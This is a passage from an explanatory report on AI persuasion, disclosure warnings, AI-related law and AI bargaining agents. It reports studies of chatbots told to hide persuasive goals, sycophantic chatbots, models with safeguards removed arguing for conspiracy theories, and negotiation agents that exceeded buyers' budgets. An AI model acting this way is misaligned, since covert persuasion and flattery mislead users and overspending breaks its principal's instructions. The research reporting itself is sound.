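The result may also depend on the chatbot's instruction to hide its goal. People may have reacted more to the secrecy than to the goal, and a shop's chatbot might have no such instruction to reveal. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr note that their design can't separate the effects of the purpose, the method and the secrecy. They also used one model and one style of persuasion, and chose policies on which AI had been persuasive before. People may stop noticing such a card after seeing it many times. On the other hand, participants had to stay for at least two rounds, while a voter who reads such a card at home can close the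 chat.

### Warning people about AI in general

A general warning about AI persuasion may help people even if they don't know which side a particular chatbot is on. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two preregistered experiments in which 3,208 Americans discussed political topics with an AI. Some first read a short warning that AI models can have motives beyond giving accurate information, that people can "prompt" them to persuade, and that they may emphasise one side of an issue. Across the two experiments, warnings reduced the change in people's views by 48 percent (interval 37 to 60 percent).

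In the second experiment, some participants also learned which position the AI would argue for. The general warning reduced the shift by 3.2 points, and the one that named the AI's position reduced it by 3.5. The reported test implies a confidence interval of about 3 points either side of that 0.3-point difference, so naming the position may have added anything from no protection to almost as much as the general warning gave.

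Unlike an AI label, the general warning gives people a reason to think about motives. It left their overall trust in generative AI about the same.

Warnings have been less successful against flattery. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, asked 2,610 people to discuss a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot instructed to treat their behaviour as reasonable and justified. A banner reading "This chatbot is AI, not human" had no detectable effect. Banners warning that the chatbot might agree with people even when they were wrong made participants trust it less and see it as less objective, but did not clearly change how right they thought they had been or how willing they were to repair the relationship. Small effects remain possible, since the intervals for how right people felt reached about 0.2 standard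 deviations.

The difference may lie in what people have to do to heed the warning. The AI in the political experiments mostly argued against a person's existing view, so a suspicious listener could keep that view. The flattering chatbot told people what they probably wanted to hear, and resisting it meant accepting that they might have been wrong. A first-time buyer who already wants an expensive camera is in a similar position when the shop's chatbot praises his choice.

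A warning and "Sponsored" labels did little, if anything, to make a chatbot less persuasive to people choosing an e-book. This may be partly because a shopper with no opinion of the books has nothing to fall back on. Even if she distrusts the chatbot's description of five unfamiliar books, she still has to pick one, and the chatbot has supplied most of what she knows about them.

### Warnings can weaken true claims too

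In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, the disclosure halved the chatbot's effect even though an automated check rated 96 percent of the claims as accurate. Accurate claims can still be one-sided, so participants were not necessarily worse off for resisting them.

The downside is clearer when the chatbot is correcting a mistake. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as that every job an immigrant takes leaves one fewer for US citizens. ChatGPT discussed the belief with them for three rounds, with instructions to argue truthfully for the economists' view.

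Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the political party they opposed. Others read a stronger version that added facts about OpenAI head Sam Altman's political donations and statements, and showed a photograph of him with a politician from that party.

| What participants read first | Fall in agreement with the mistaken belief, on a scale from 0 to 4 | Persuasion lost |
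|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.20 | – |
| Warning of bias towards the other party | 0.93 | 23% |
| The same warning, with details about Altman | 0.86 | 28% |

The share of people who abandoned the belief completely fell from 34 percent without a warning to 22 percent with the strongest one. Another group read that AI companies try to reduce bias but do not fully succeed. This milder text had no detectable effect, perhaps because it gave people no reason to think the chatbot was working against them.

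Republicans read that ChatGPT leaned left and Democrats read that it leaned right, although both talked to the same model with the same instructions. The warnings weakened persuasion in both parties, and the effect did not differ significantly between them. A warning can therefore work whether or not it describes a chatbot's real bias, and a politician or a rival company could use one to discredit an honest adviser. Participants who read the strongest warning wrote and argued more, as people did in the UK experiment when they knew the chatbot's purpose.

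Suppose a warning halves the influence of every chatbot, honest or dishonest, and an honest chatbot's influence does as much good as a dishonest one's does harm. Putting the warning on every chatbot then helps only if dishonest ones have more than half of the total influence. A homeowner who asks an ordinary assistant whether her insurance covers floods may be worse off if she doubts a correct answer. She has more reason to doubt an answer from the insurer's own sales agent. It would make sense to put warnings only on chatbots instructed to persuade, though even some of those, such as one that urges people to quit smoking, may be right.

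Orchinik and Rand call for research on making people more discerning rather than more sceptical in general. To test for discernment, researchers could randomly vary both the warning and whether the AI argues for a true or a false answer. A useful warning would reduce belief in false answers more than belief in true ones.

### How persuaders can respond to disclosure

Real advisers can react to a disclosure, but the chatbot in the UK experiment could not, because its server had no record of which card each person had seen. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), people estimated the value of coins in a jar after seeing it briefly from a distance. Advisers who had examined the jar more closely gave them a suggested figure. Some advisers earned more when the person's estimate was accurate, and others when it was high.

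In one study, advisers with a reason to exaggerate did so more when their listeners knew about that reason. The listeners discounted the advice, but not by enough to make up for the extra exaggeration, so disclosure left them worse off. The researchers suggested that advisers may exaggerate more because they expect listeners to discount their advice, and that they may feel freer to exaggerate once they have given fair warning.

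Making a seller disclose his commission could lead a buyer to pay more, as in this invented example of a camera worth $60. A seller who keeps quiet about his commission says the camera is worth $80, and the buyer takes off $10 and pays $70. When the seller has to reveal the commission, he says the camera is worth $95. The buyer is more suspicious and takes off $20, but she still pays $75.

A company that has to disclose its chatbot's purpose can rewrite the instructions, try many versions on customers and keep the one that sells most, so the chatbot's pitch can change without the AI having any sense of moral permission. One version might make bolder claims, while another might joke about its commission and then admit a small flaw in the product to seem honest. The experiments with fixed chatbots measure how listeners respond to disclosure, but not how sellers would. A fuller test would give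 a company a few weeks to adjust its chatbot after the disclosure began, then measure what customers bought and paid.

### Do novices benefit more?

In theory, intent disclosure should prevent larger mistakes among novices than among experts. In the washing machine example, suspicion of the shop's chatbot reduced the novice's movement by 6 points and the expert's by about 3. Proportionally, though, the expert benefited more, because suspicion removed about 70 percent of her movement and less than 40 percent of the novice's.

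Gallegos and colleagues found no sign that people's prior knowledge of the policy, experience with AI or education changed the effect of an AI label. The label also had no detectable effect on average, so this is weak evidence about whether a more effective disclosure would help novices. However, older people responded less favourably to a message labelled as an AI's than to one labelled as a human expert's.

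The experiment on economic beliefs is more informative, because its warnings worked. DiGiuseppe and Robison asked participants to rate their own knowledge of the topic and found no evidence that the warnings affected people with high and low ratings differently. All the participants held a belief that economists reject, so some who rated their knowledge highly were probably overconfident.

The comparison between knowledgeable participants and the rest was also imprecise. The strongest warning reduced persuasion by 0.34 points on the 0 to 4 scale, with a standard error of 0.086. If half the participants counted as knowledgeable, the standard error of the difference between the two groups would be about 0.17. The study would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.48 points, which would occur if the warning reduced persuasion by 0.58 points in one group and 0.10 in the other.

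Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that people's initial support for the policy did not significantly change how much the disclosure increased anger or counterarguing. They did not examine people's knowledge. Orchinik and Rand's main results are averages that do not separate novices from experts.

Disclosure could narrow the gap even if it reduces persuasion by the same proportion for everyone. Suppose a misleading chatbot moves novices 12 points and experts 6, and a warning halves both effects. The gap then shrinks from 6 points to 3. The same warning on an honest chatbot would make novices lose twice as much useful learning as experts. A warning could also widen the gap if experts are more likely to read it.

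Even a warning that works only makes a credulous camera buyer sceptical, and a sceptical buyer still can't judge which camera is better. Mandatory disclosure can at least help novices who don't treat a seller's silence as a bad sign. The unravelling result, which predicts that sellers will disclose voluntarily, assumes that buyers do treat silence that way.

### European rules on AI

Under Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, companies that provide AI systems meant to interact with people must design them so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small firms.

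The EU delayed parts of a separate duty to mark AI-generated content in a way that software can detect. Providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to start marking content and have until 2 February 2027 to make watermark detection work across systems, according to Paul, Weiss' *EU Finalises Transparency Rules for AI Generated Content*. The EU did not delay the duty to tell people that they are talking to an AI.

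The law takes some differences in knowledge into account. A provider has to judge whether it would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person that a chatbot is an AI. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) advise providers to consider how much their likely audience knows about AI. A provider can't rely on the exception for obvious cases if the public using its chatbot includes people with low AI literacy who might not recognise it. This helps people who know little about AI, but almost everyone in the UK experiment recognised the chatbot without a label and still changed their views.

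Under the guidelines, AI agents that carry out tasks such as negotiating contracts or making purchases should also disclose whom they are acting for, as well as the fact that they are AI. The guidelines are not binding, but this disclosure would help someone who doesn't know which company or campaign is behind a message. The guidelines also cover people who represent a business, including the box maker from the previous section, whom EU consumer law doesn't protect. He probably already knows that the chatbot works for the retailer, so he would gain more from knowing that it has instructions to trade early payment for the largest discount he will accept.

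Article 5 of the AI Act bans AI that uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to impair people's ability to make an informed decision. It also bans AI that exploits vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Both bans apply only if the AI materially distorts someone's behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

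The EU AI Act does not list lack of expertise as a vulnerability. A chatbot that targets elderly people with a ruinous investment might break the law, but one that recognises a healthy, well-off 35-year-old as a first-time camera buyer and charges him $30 more probably would not. The Act's ban on manipulative techniques protects both novices and experts, but a small overcharge is unlikely to count as significant harm. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, added bans to Article 5 on AI that produces intimate images of people without their consent and on AI that produces child sexual abuse material. It also requires companies to take measures to support AI literacy among their staff, rather than ensure a sufficient level of it, and this weaker duty does not extend to their customers.

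### Consumer and election law

Older EU consumer law comes closer to protecting novices. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive judges a sales practice by its effect on the average consumer, who is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. If a seller aims a practice at a particular group, the test is its effect on the average member of that group. A chatbot advertised as a guide to buying a first camera would therefore have to be fair to the average beginner.

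The directive gives further protection to clearly identifiable groups who are especially vulnerable because of mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity, if the seller could reasonably foresee the effect on them. A novice who believes that every camera is good could count as credulous. But this protection is for groups, and a chatbot can treat one customer as a novice because of a single question. Her lawyer might have to show that the seller's system generally treats beginners this way, which could require evidence from thousands of conversations that only the seller can see.

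The same directive requires a form of intent disclosure. It treats hiding a practice's commercial intent as misleading if the intent is not apparent from the context and hiding it is likely to affect the average consumer's decision. But many shoppers will already assume that a shop's chatbot is there to sell them something, so the shop may not have to tell them that the chatbot has instructions to promote five particular products and play down the rest.

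The European Commission has also been preparing a Digital Fairness Act to update online consumer protection, including the rules on manipulative design and unfair personalisation. The Commission's 2026 work programme scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of that year. The European Parliament and the member states would then have to agree on a text, so the Act places no duties on sellers yet.

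EU Regulation 2024/900 requires political advertisements to carry a label and name their sponsor. Sponsors that use personal data to target people must also explain the main reasons a person is seeing the advertisement. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr note that the regulation does not govern AI chatbots, but they consider it a better model than the AI label because it tells people about the interests behind a message. The disclosure they tested revealed more than a sponsor's name, so their results do not show how well naming the sponsor would work by itself.

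American state laws have mostly focused on whether people know they are dealing with a machine. California's 2018 bot law prohibits using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to deceive them into a purchase or influence their vote. A 2025 Maine law requires businesses to tell consumers when they are dealing with a chatbot they might reasonably mistake for a person. In Utah, a business generally has to disclose its use of AI when a customer clearly asks. California and New York also have laws on companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or emotional support. Another New York law, passed in 2025, instead requires many businesses to post a notice when an algorithm uses a customer's personal data to set the price.

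| Rule | What people learn | Closest experimental evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Article 50 of the EU AI Act, and state laws on chatbot identity | They are talking to an AI | No detectable effect on persuasion by a chatbot or a written message |
| Commission guidelines on AI agents | Whom the agent acts for | No direct test |
| EU ban on hiding commercial intent | The message is meant to sell, if that isn't apparent | A warning and "Sponsored" labels had little or no effect on book choices |
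| Regulation 2024/900 | The sponsor of a political advertisement, and why they are seeing it | Related to intent disclosure, which halved persuasion but revealed much more |
| New York's pricing law | An algorithm used their data to set the price | No direct test |

None of these rules requires companies to show people their chatbot's instructions, which was the most effective disclosure in the UK experiment. A law could require a short summary of the instructions before the conversation starts, such as "This assistant has instructions to recommend our own brand." Companies would have a reason to make the summary sound harmless, which is why Rauchfleisch and Jungherr argue that such disclosures should be binding and open to audit. An auditor could compare the summary with the chatbot's instructions. The auditor could also compare it with a sample of conversations, in case the company had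 trained the model to favour its products without written instructions.

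## Bargaining agents of unequal quality

A buyer who knows that a chatbot works for the seller still has to agree on a price with it. One proposed remedy is a counter-agent, an AI that acts for the weaker side. This section considers delegates, which are counter-agents that do the bargaining themselves. If a delegate bargains as well as the seller's agent, the buyer's own inexperience should matter much less. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, in *The Coasean Singularity?*, expect agents to be adopted early in markets where one side deals far more often than the other, such as housing, where a family may buy once a decade from people who sell homes every day. They argue that an agent that draws on millions of past transactions could give every user the bargaining power of a frequent trader.

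Part of that power is being willing to ask. Canadian Auto Dealer's *The buyer brings backup* describes research in which car buyers would pay about $1,100 more to avoid haggling, and people declined to negotiate about half the time. A car-buying agent from the company CarEdge contacts several dealers using a throwaway email address and phone number, and negotiates the full price while the customer is at work. Someone who would never have asked for a discount could gain from even a mediocre agent, as long as the dealer's agent isn't much better.

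### A market with two grades of agent

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes an experiment in which 69 employees of the company, which develops the Claude models, let AI agents trade their belongings for a week in December 2025. Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to negotiate. Anthropic turned the answers into instructions for the agent and gave each person $100 to spend. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals in a Slack channel without consulting anyone.

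Anthropic ran four copies of this market at once. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. Only one of the all-Opus markets was real. It produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees met to exchange the goods.

| Outcome | Estimated effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | p-value |
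|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | +2.07 | .001 |
| Price received for the same item | +$2.68 | .030 |
| Price paid for the same item | −$2.45 | .015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | +0.22 | .378 |

The median price was $12 and the mean about $20, so these differences are large relative to the prices. A broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did.

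The two price estimates can be combined to compare each pairing with a deal between two Haiku agents:

| | Haiku buys | Opus buys |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku sells | $0 | −$2.45 |
| Opus sells | +$2.68 | +$0.23 |

A buyer pays less and a seller earns more by upgrading to a stronger agent, whichever agent the other side uses. If both upgrade, the price ends up almost where it started. This assumes that the effects of the two upgrades on the price add together, as Anthropic's statistical model does.

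People with the weaker agent did not clearly notice the disadvantage. Someone whose agent sells a bike for $38 has no easy way to find out that another agent would have got $65. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, deals made by Opus averaged 4.05 and deals made by Haiku 4.06. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. When they ranked what they had bought and sold in each, 17 preferred the Opus market and 11 the Haiku one, a split that could easily be chance. The sample is too small to rule out that some people noticed a small difference.

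Because Anthropic assigned the models at random, the results can't be due to better bargainers choosing Opus. The price estimates are less certain, since they cover only items that sold, and Anthropic notes that Opus may have found better opportunities. The participants were volunteers from a single AI company who mostly traded cheap things with colleagues. The experiment measures how much people lose by having a worse agent, but Anthropic did not compare experienced hagglers with beginners.

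### What weaker agents lose

In a simulation with much more expensive goods, having a weak agent cost sellers more than it cost buyers. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine AI models bargain with one another over 50 products, including electronics, vehicles and real estate. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller's agent knew the wholesale cost. The researchers gave each buyer's agent one of five budgets, from 20 percent below the wholesale cost to 20 percent above the retail price.

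The estimated losses from using a weak agent come from comparing 39 negotiations that ended in a deal under every pairing in the table. DeepSeek-R1 was the strong agent. Newer models have since superseded all the models tested, so the sizes of the losses are out of date.

| Buyer's agent | Seller's agent | Average discount from retail | Change in average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.1% | – |
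| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0% | +2.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | +1.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 17.4% | −14.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-14B | 11.3% | −6.9% |

Buyers with weak agents paid 1 to 2 percent more, while sellers with weak agents received 7 to 14 percent less. The paper describes the sellers' losses as lost profit, but the percentages are differences in payments, so profits must have fallen by more. A shop that buys a camera for $80 and normally sells it for $100 loses 70 percent of its profit if a weak agent sells it for $86. The average payment was about $1.4 million, so a few property deals dominate the last column.

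Some agents also broke their instructions by exceeding the buyer's budget. Across all budgets, Qwen2.5-7B did so in 11.8 percent of cases, GPT-3.5 in 6.3 percent and DeepSeek-R1 in 1.7 percent. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* gives the example of a buyer who wanted to spend $500 on an iPhone but whose agent agreed to pay $900. None of the agents overspent when the budget was at or above the retail price, so the danger was greatest for buyers with little money, whose agents should have refused the deal.

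Agents tended to accept the first price within budget, and the average discount was almost nine percentage points smaller with the most generous budgets than with the tightest. Part of this difference is arithmetic, because a buyer with a low limit can only close a deal at a low price. But some agents also revealed a high budget and then paid more than the retail price. A first-time camera buyer who doesn't know the going rate might set a high limit to be safe, and his agent could stop haggling as soon as the price falls below it.

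Stronger models almost never make the worst of these mistakes. In the supply-chain negotiations in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, the weakest of three model tiers accepted loss-making contracts in 19.2 percent of cases, the middle tier in 0.6 percent and the strongest tier in none. Two older models that do not reason before they answer accounted for nearly all these contracts.

Differences in how much agents win have lasted longer. When GPT-5.2 sold to the weaker GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-mini got 35 percent of the surplus, the total gain from the deal. When GPT-5.2 was the buyer instead, it got 52 percent. But general ability was a poor predictor of results between models from different companies. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, a highly capable model, kept 27 percent of the surplus when it sold to other companies' leading models, while Google's Gemini-3-Pro kept 48 percent.

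A high deal rate doesn't show that an agent bargains well either. *TERMS-Bench* (2026) tested 13 agents and scored them on how much of the surplus they captured. Among those that reached a deal at least 97 percent of the time, scores ranged from 0.52 to 0.69, and the lowest-scoring of these agents closed the most deals. A novice who judges an agent by whether it gets a deal could easily choose a poor one.

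### People who write better instructions

Even identical agents can get very different results depending on who instructs them. In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), Imas, Lee and Misra asked people to write instructions for AI agents that would negotiate over a used Toyota Camry. Each person wrote one set for a buyer and another for a seller. The seller could trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, so there was $4,000 to divide. Participants saw examples of good and bad instructions, could run as many practice negotiations as they liked, and earned larger bonuses when their agents won more.

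Although all the participants had the same goal and the same facts about the car, their agents' results varied at least as much as the results of people who haggled over the same car themselves. If the AI had been the only source of variation, everyone's agents would have done about equally well on average. Gender, personality and other personal characteristics accounted for about 17 percent of the variation, even though the agents had none of this information. The wording of the instructions accounted for about 63 percent.

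Imas and colleagues suggest that machine fluency, or skill at instructing agents, could become a new source of inequality. A retired carpet dealer who knows when to walk away might only tell his agent to "get me a good price". Someone who hates haggling but has spent months working with AI agents could get a better deal than him by telling her agent what to offer first, how much to concede each time and when to leave.

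A fluent agent still needs good instructions, and writing them often takes subject knowledge. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a test of personal agents that deal with landlords, insurers and car dealers, gives each agent a value at which to accept immediately and another below which it must never accept. In 47 percent of the situations, the agent also has orders not to mention a sensitive fact. A first-time buyer may not know what values to set or which facts would weaken his position. The Camry experiment supplied the prices, so it probably understates how much experts' and novices' instructions would differ outside a laboratory.

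Novices may overlook an agent's patience setting. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, the researchers told both agents how much each side would lose from delay. When the buyer would lose little and the seller a lot, buyers got 71 percent of the surplus. When the positions were reversed, buyers got 40 percent. A user can tell an agent to act patiently regardless of the actual losses from delay, so anyone who thinks of this tactic can use it. Patience is not always the best choice, however, because the best setting varied with the model and with whether it was buying or selling.

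### Why instructions seemed to matter less at Anthropic

In Project Deal, telling an agent to bargain hard had no significant effect. Anthropic had Claude read the interviews and identify the people who had asked for aggressive negotiation. Sellers who had asked for it got about $6 more per item, but nearly all of that was because they started with higher asking prices. Buyers who had asked for it paid an estimated 56 cents more than other buyers. Anthropic acknowledges that this is somewhat at odds with the Camry experiment.

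The estimate for buyers is imprecise. Its p-value of .778 implies a 95 percent confidence interval from paying about $3.30 less to paying about $4.50 more. Hard bargaining could therefore have saved buyers as much as Opus did, or raised their price by more than Opus lowered it.

The two studies also measured different things. Anthropic tested one feature of the instructions, and it may not be a helpful one. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) ran a competition in which people designed and refined instructions for agents, which then took part in more than 180,000 negotiations. Warmth helped the agents reach deals, according to MIT Sloan. If warm agents close more deals but tough ones win more from each, a simple comparison of tough and gentle instructions could show no difference, even though the wording as a whole matters a great deal.

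The interviews may also have made participants' instructions more equal in quality. Claude asked everyone about the same topics and followed up on vague answers, so participants didn't have to know what information an agent needs. In the Camry experiment, people had to write the whole strategy themselves. If interviews reduce the advantage of machine fluency, they could be a simple way to help novices. An experiment could test this by randomly assigning people either to write their own instructions or to answer an agent's questions.

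The studies also disagree about how much the model matters. Imas and colleagues found that better models made little difference. But how much a factor appears to matter depends on how much it varies in the experiment. Anthropic compared its largest model with its smallest and gathered everyone's instructions in the same way, whereas the Camry experiment had people write their instructions from scratch. In a market where both models and instructions vary widely, weaker models and worse instructions could easily both put people at a disadvantage.

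### Handing over control

A delegate can help only if people let it act. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of offering the same AI to 243 people. An adviser suggested a move, which the person could use, change or ignore. A coach commented on a move the person had drafted, and a delegate made the move for the person.

Participants played in groups of three and traded coloured chips that were worth different amounts to each player. They took turns proposing a swap, such as seven red chips for three green ones, which the other two could accept or decline. Every group played three games, one with each kind of help, and people could always choose to play without it. Separate groups played with no AI at all and achieved 53.7 percent of the largest possible gain.

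| Type of help | Said they would choose it again | Change in the group's gain, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser | 44% | +0.6 |
| Coach | 15% | +2.6 |
| Delegate | 19% | +8.4 |

The remaining 21 percent wanted no AI. Only the estimate for the delegate was large, but it was not significant after correction for multiple tests (p = .10). The increase for individual players was smaller and also not significant.

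When people asked the AI adviser for an offer, they changed it 29 percent of the time, and about half of those changes made the trade smaller. After hearing from the AI coach, only about 30 percent revised the offer they had drafted. The AI tended to propose large, lopsided swaps that created more value in total, while people preferred small, even ones.

These results are encouraging for delegates, but the game suited them unusually well. A good swap made both players better off, so an agent could help its user without making the other player worse off. A camera buyer's agent has less room to do this, because every dollar it saves the buyer comes from the seller. Players who didn't use the delegate in games where it was available also gained more than people in the groups without AI. That difference was not significant after correction either, and the researchers warn that stronger players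 may have chosen to play for themselves.

Participants who found the game more demanding earned less and were more likely to want some kind of AI help. This suggests that the people who need a delegate most may be less reluctant to use one. But the researchers did not test whether the delegate helped novices more than experts.

It can also be sensible for users to keep some control. One of the agents in Project Deal bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had, a mistake he would have caught immediately. Zhu, Thain and colleagues propose letting the agent act by default but giving the user a short time to veto each deal. That would catch the duplicate snowboard, but it would help less if a novice's agent had agreed to pay too much, since the novice would need to know the going price to notice.

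### When delegation narrows the gap

The experiments described here do not directly compare what novices and experts gain from using an agent. An invented example can show what would have to be true for the gap to shrink. Suppose that when haggling with a seller's AI over a camera, a novice overpays by $40 and an expert by $10. If both send agents instead and give them good instructions, either would overpay by $30 with a free agent, $15 with a standard one, and $5 with a premium one. Vague instructions would add $10.

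| What each side sends | Novice overpays | Expert overpays | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents | $40 | $10 | $30 |
| The expert still haggles herself, the novice sends a standard agent | $15 | $10 | $5 |
| Both send a standard agent with good instructions | $15 | $15 | $0 |
| The same, but the novice's instructions are vague | $25 | $15 | $10 |
| Free agent for the novice, premium for the expert | $30 | $5 | $25 |
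| The same, but the novice's instructions are vague | $40 | $5 | $35 |

Equal agents narrow the gap because the novice has further to catch up. The expert wouldn't even want the standard agent, since she does better by herself. Once the agents differ, the outcome depends on three amounts:

*change in the gap = difference due to the agents + difference due to the instructions − gap without agents*

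In the last row this is 25 + 10 − 30, so the gap widens by $5. It widens because the expert gains, while the novice is no worse off than he was without an agent.

Money can now also matter more than expertise. A rich novice who gives a premium agent vague instructions overpays by $15, while a poor expert who gives a free agent good instructions overpays by $30. The average gap between novices and experts could therefore shrink while the gap between rich and poor buyers grew, and measuring only expertise would not reveal the second change.

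There are economic reasons to expect good agents to become cheap. The best human negotiators are scarce and expensive, but software costs almost nothing to copy, as Shahidi and colleagues point out. An agent's time is also cheap, so it can approach many sellers at once and keep talking for weeks, and a seller can't wear it down by stalling. A novice whose agent collects twenty quotes needs less haggling skill because he can take the best one.

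But running an agent for longer takes computing power. If more computing power leads to better deals, Shahidi and colleagues expect the price of an agent to rise with the stakes, and people who already make large transactions may gain the most from a strong agent. Suppose a premium agent costs $20 a month and saves 2 percent, about the most that a better agent saved buyers in the Risky Game. It pays for itself only for someone who spends at least $1,000 a month on things with negotiable prices. A novice buying a $20,000 car could subscribe for one month and save $400, but he would have to know that agents differ in quality, and the Anthropic employees did not seem to notice when theirs was worse.

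Shahidi and colleagues doubt that agent quality will keep rising indefinitely with computing power, and some evidence supports them. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* reports that letting GPT-5.2 reason for longer led to faster agreements but did not detectably change the split between buyer and seller. Giving extra reasoning to only one side might have a different effect. If the returns to computing power level off, agents may become free services supported by advertising, or come in free and premium versions. An agent that earns money from advertisers would have a reason to favour some sellers over others, even though the buyer hired it to avoid that kind of bias.

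Delegation should also work better for people who can easily say what they want. Someone selling a house mostly cares about price and speed, while a buyer may care about schools, noise, light and much else. A novice is often unsure what matters, so his agent may get an excellent price on a camera that doesn't suit him. The agent could help by first asking how he plans to use the camera. *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026) cites research by Anthropic in which skilled users mostly treated AI as a partner to think with instead of handing over the whole task. People with little AI experience may be more likely to hand it over before they have worked out what they want.

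Whose interests an agent serves may matter as much as its ability. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish agents that users bring with them from "bowling-shoe" agents, which a marketplace lends its customers the way a bowling alley lends shoes. A marketplace's agent is easy to use and may know more about the products on sale, but its operator can steer buyers towards whatever earns the operator the most. Marketplaces may also restrict outside agents. If experts bring their own agents and novices accept the marketplace's, both groups could have equally capable negotiators, but only the experts' agents would work entirely for their users.

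## AI advisers that check or answer the persuader

Someone who doesn't want an AI agent to bargain for her can still consult an AI adviser and make the decision herself. The adviser can check the seller's claims, point out alternatives the seller left out, or argue the other side.

### From the seller's claim to the buyer's decision

Suppose a camera shop's AI recommends a $400 camera to a first-time buyer. It tells him that this model has the fastest autofocus in its price range and that the price goes up tonight. He copies the conversation into his own AI adviser, which looks up test results and past prices. It reports that a $340 camera focuses faster and that the $400 price has not changed for six months. When he tells the shop's AI this, it replies that the cheaper camera isn't weatherproof. The adviser confirms this and asks whether he plans to take pictures in the rain. He doesn't,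 so he buys the cheaper camera.

An adviser protects a novice buyer only if the buyer asks, the adviser is right, and the buyer listens. If half of novices consult an adviser, it is right 90 percent of the time, and 70 percent of those who consult it follow its advice, it protects 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.7, or about 32 percent, of those who would have overpaid. Perfect accuracy would raise that figure only to 35 percent, but having every novice consult the adviser would double it to 63 percent. An adviser that speaks up without being asked may therefore help more than a slightly more accurate one that waits to be consulted.

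An AI adviser that is wrong can lead people to give up correct answers. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had people judge statements about COVID-19 with an AI adviser that argued for the wrong answer half the time. When it argued against a correct answer, people abandoned that answer in 51 percent of sessions.

People may also ignore good advice. In the chip-trading game that Zhu and colleagues ran, 28 percent of players never used the AI adviser to make an offer. Accepted offers made with its help created about 20 percent more value for the two traders than those made without it, but players chose when to ask, so the adviser may not have caused the whole difference. Its replies took about 11 seconds of a 60-second turn, which left less time to consider them. A seller's countdown clock could likewise leave a buyer less time to consider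 advice.

The adviser may itself be sponsored. Groundwork Collaborative's *Lindsay Owens Asks “How Do We Stop AI Agents From Becoming the Most Sophisticated Snake Oil Salesmen Yet?”* describes a study from the University of Washington and Princeton in which adding ads made AI agents more likely to suggest expensive products and payday loans. Groundwork is an advocacy group summarising other people's research, and its account is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's promise that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers. If the account is right, a buyer who uses an AI adviser to avoid a shop's sales pitch could get another sales pitch from the adviser.

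### Correcting false claims

The best evidence that one AI can reverse another AI's persuasion comes from experiments on conspiracy theories. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Each person then talked with an AI instructed to argue for or against the theory. A fact-check rated about nine in ten of the theories false. The table shows the average change in belief, on a 0–100 scale, in the first three of four studies.

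| AI model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |

Without the accuracy rule, the AI was about as good at misleading people as at informing them. People who heard the case for a conspiracy theory rated the arguments as stronger, and the AI as more collaborative, than people who heard the case against one.

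The researchers then told the people who had heard that case that the AI had misled them, and another copy of the model rebutted the first AI's false claims. With the unsafeguarded model, belief fell by 19.2 points, ending 5.8 points below its level before they heard the case. This was close to the best case for an adviser because the correction came immediately, targeted claims the researchers had identified as false, and came with a warning that the first AI had been deceptive. The camera buyer's adviser would have to find the false claims itself, perhaps after he had paid.

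Requiring the AI to be accurate cut its power to mislead by roughly two thirds, partly because in 15 percent of conversations it no longer argued for the conspiracy theory and often argued against it. Even when it did argue for the theory, it was only 64 percent as effective as the standard model without the rule. In the UK political experiments, by contrast, telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive. The results probably differ because many true facts support a debatable policy, while few support a false conspiracy theory. By the same reasoning, an accuracy rule would restrain the seller of a terrible camera more than the seller of a mediocre one.

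The AI could still mislead people with true statements by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context. An adviser that labels claims true or false would miss this. To catch it, the adviser has to supply what the seller omitted, such as the $340 camera.

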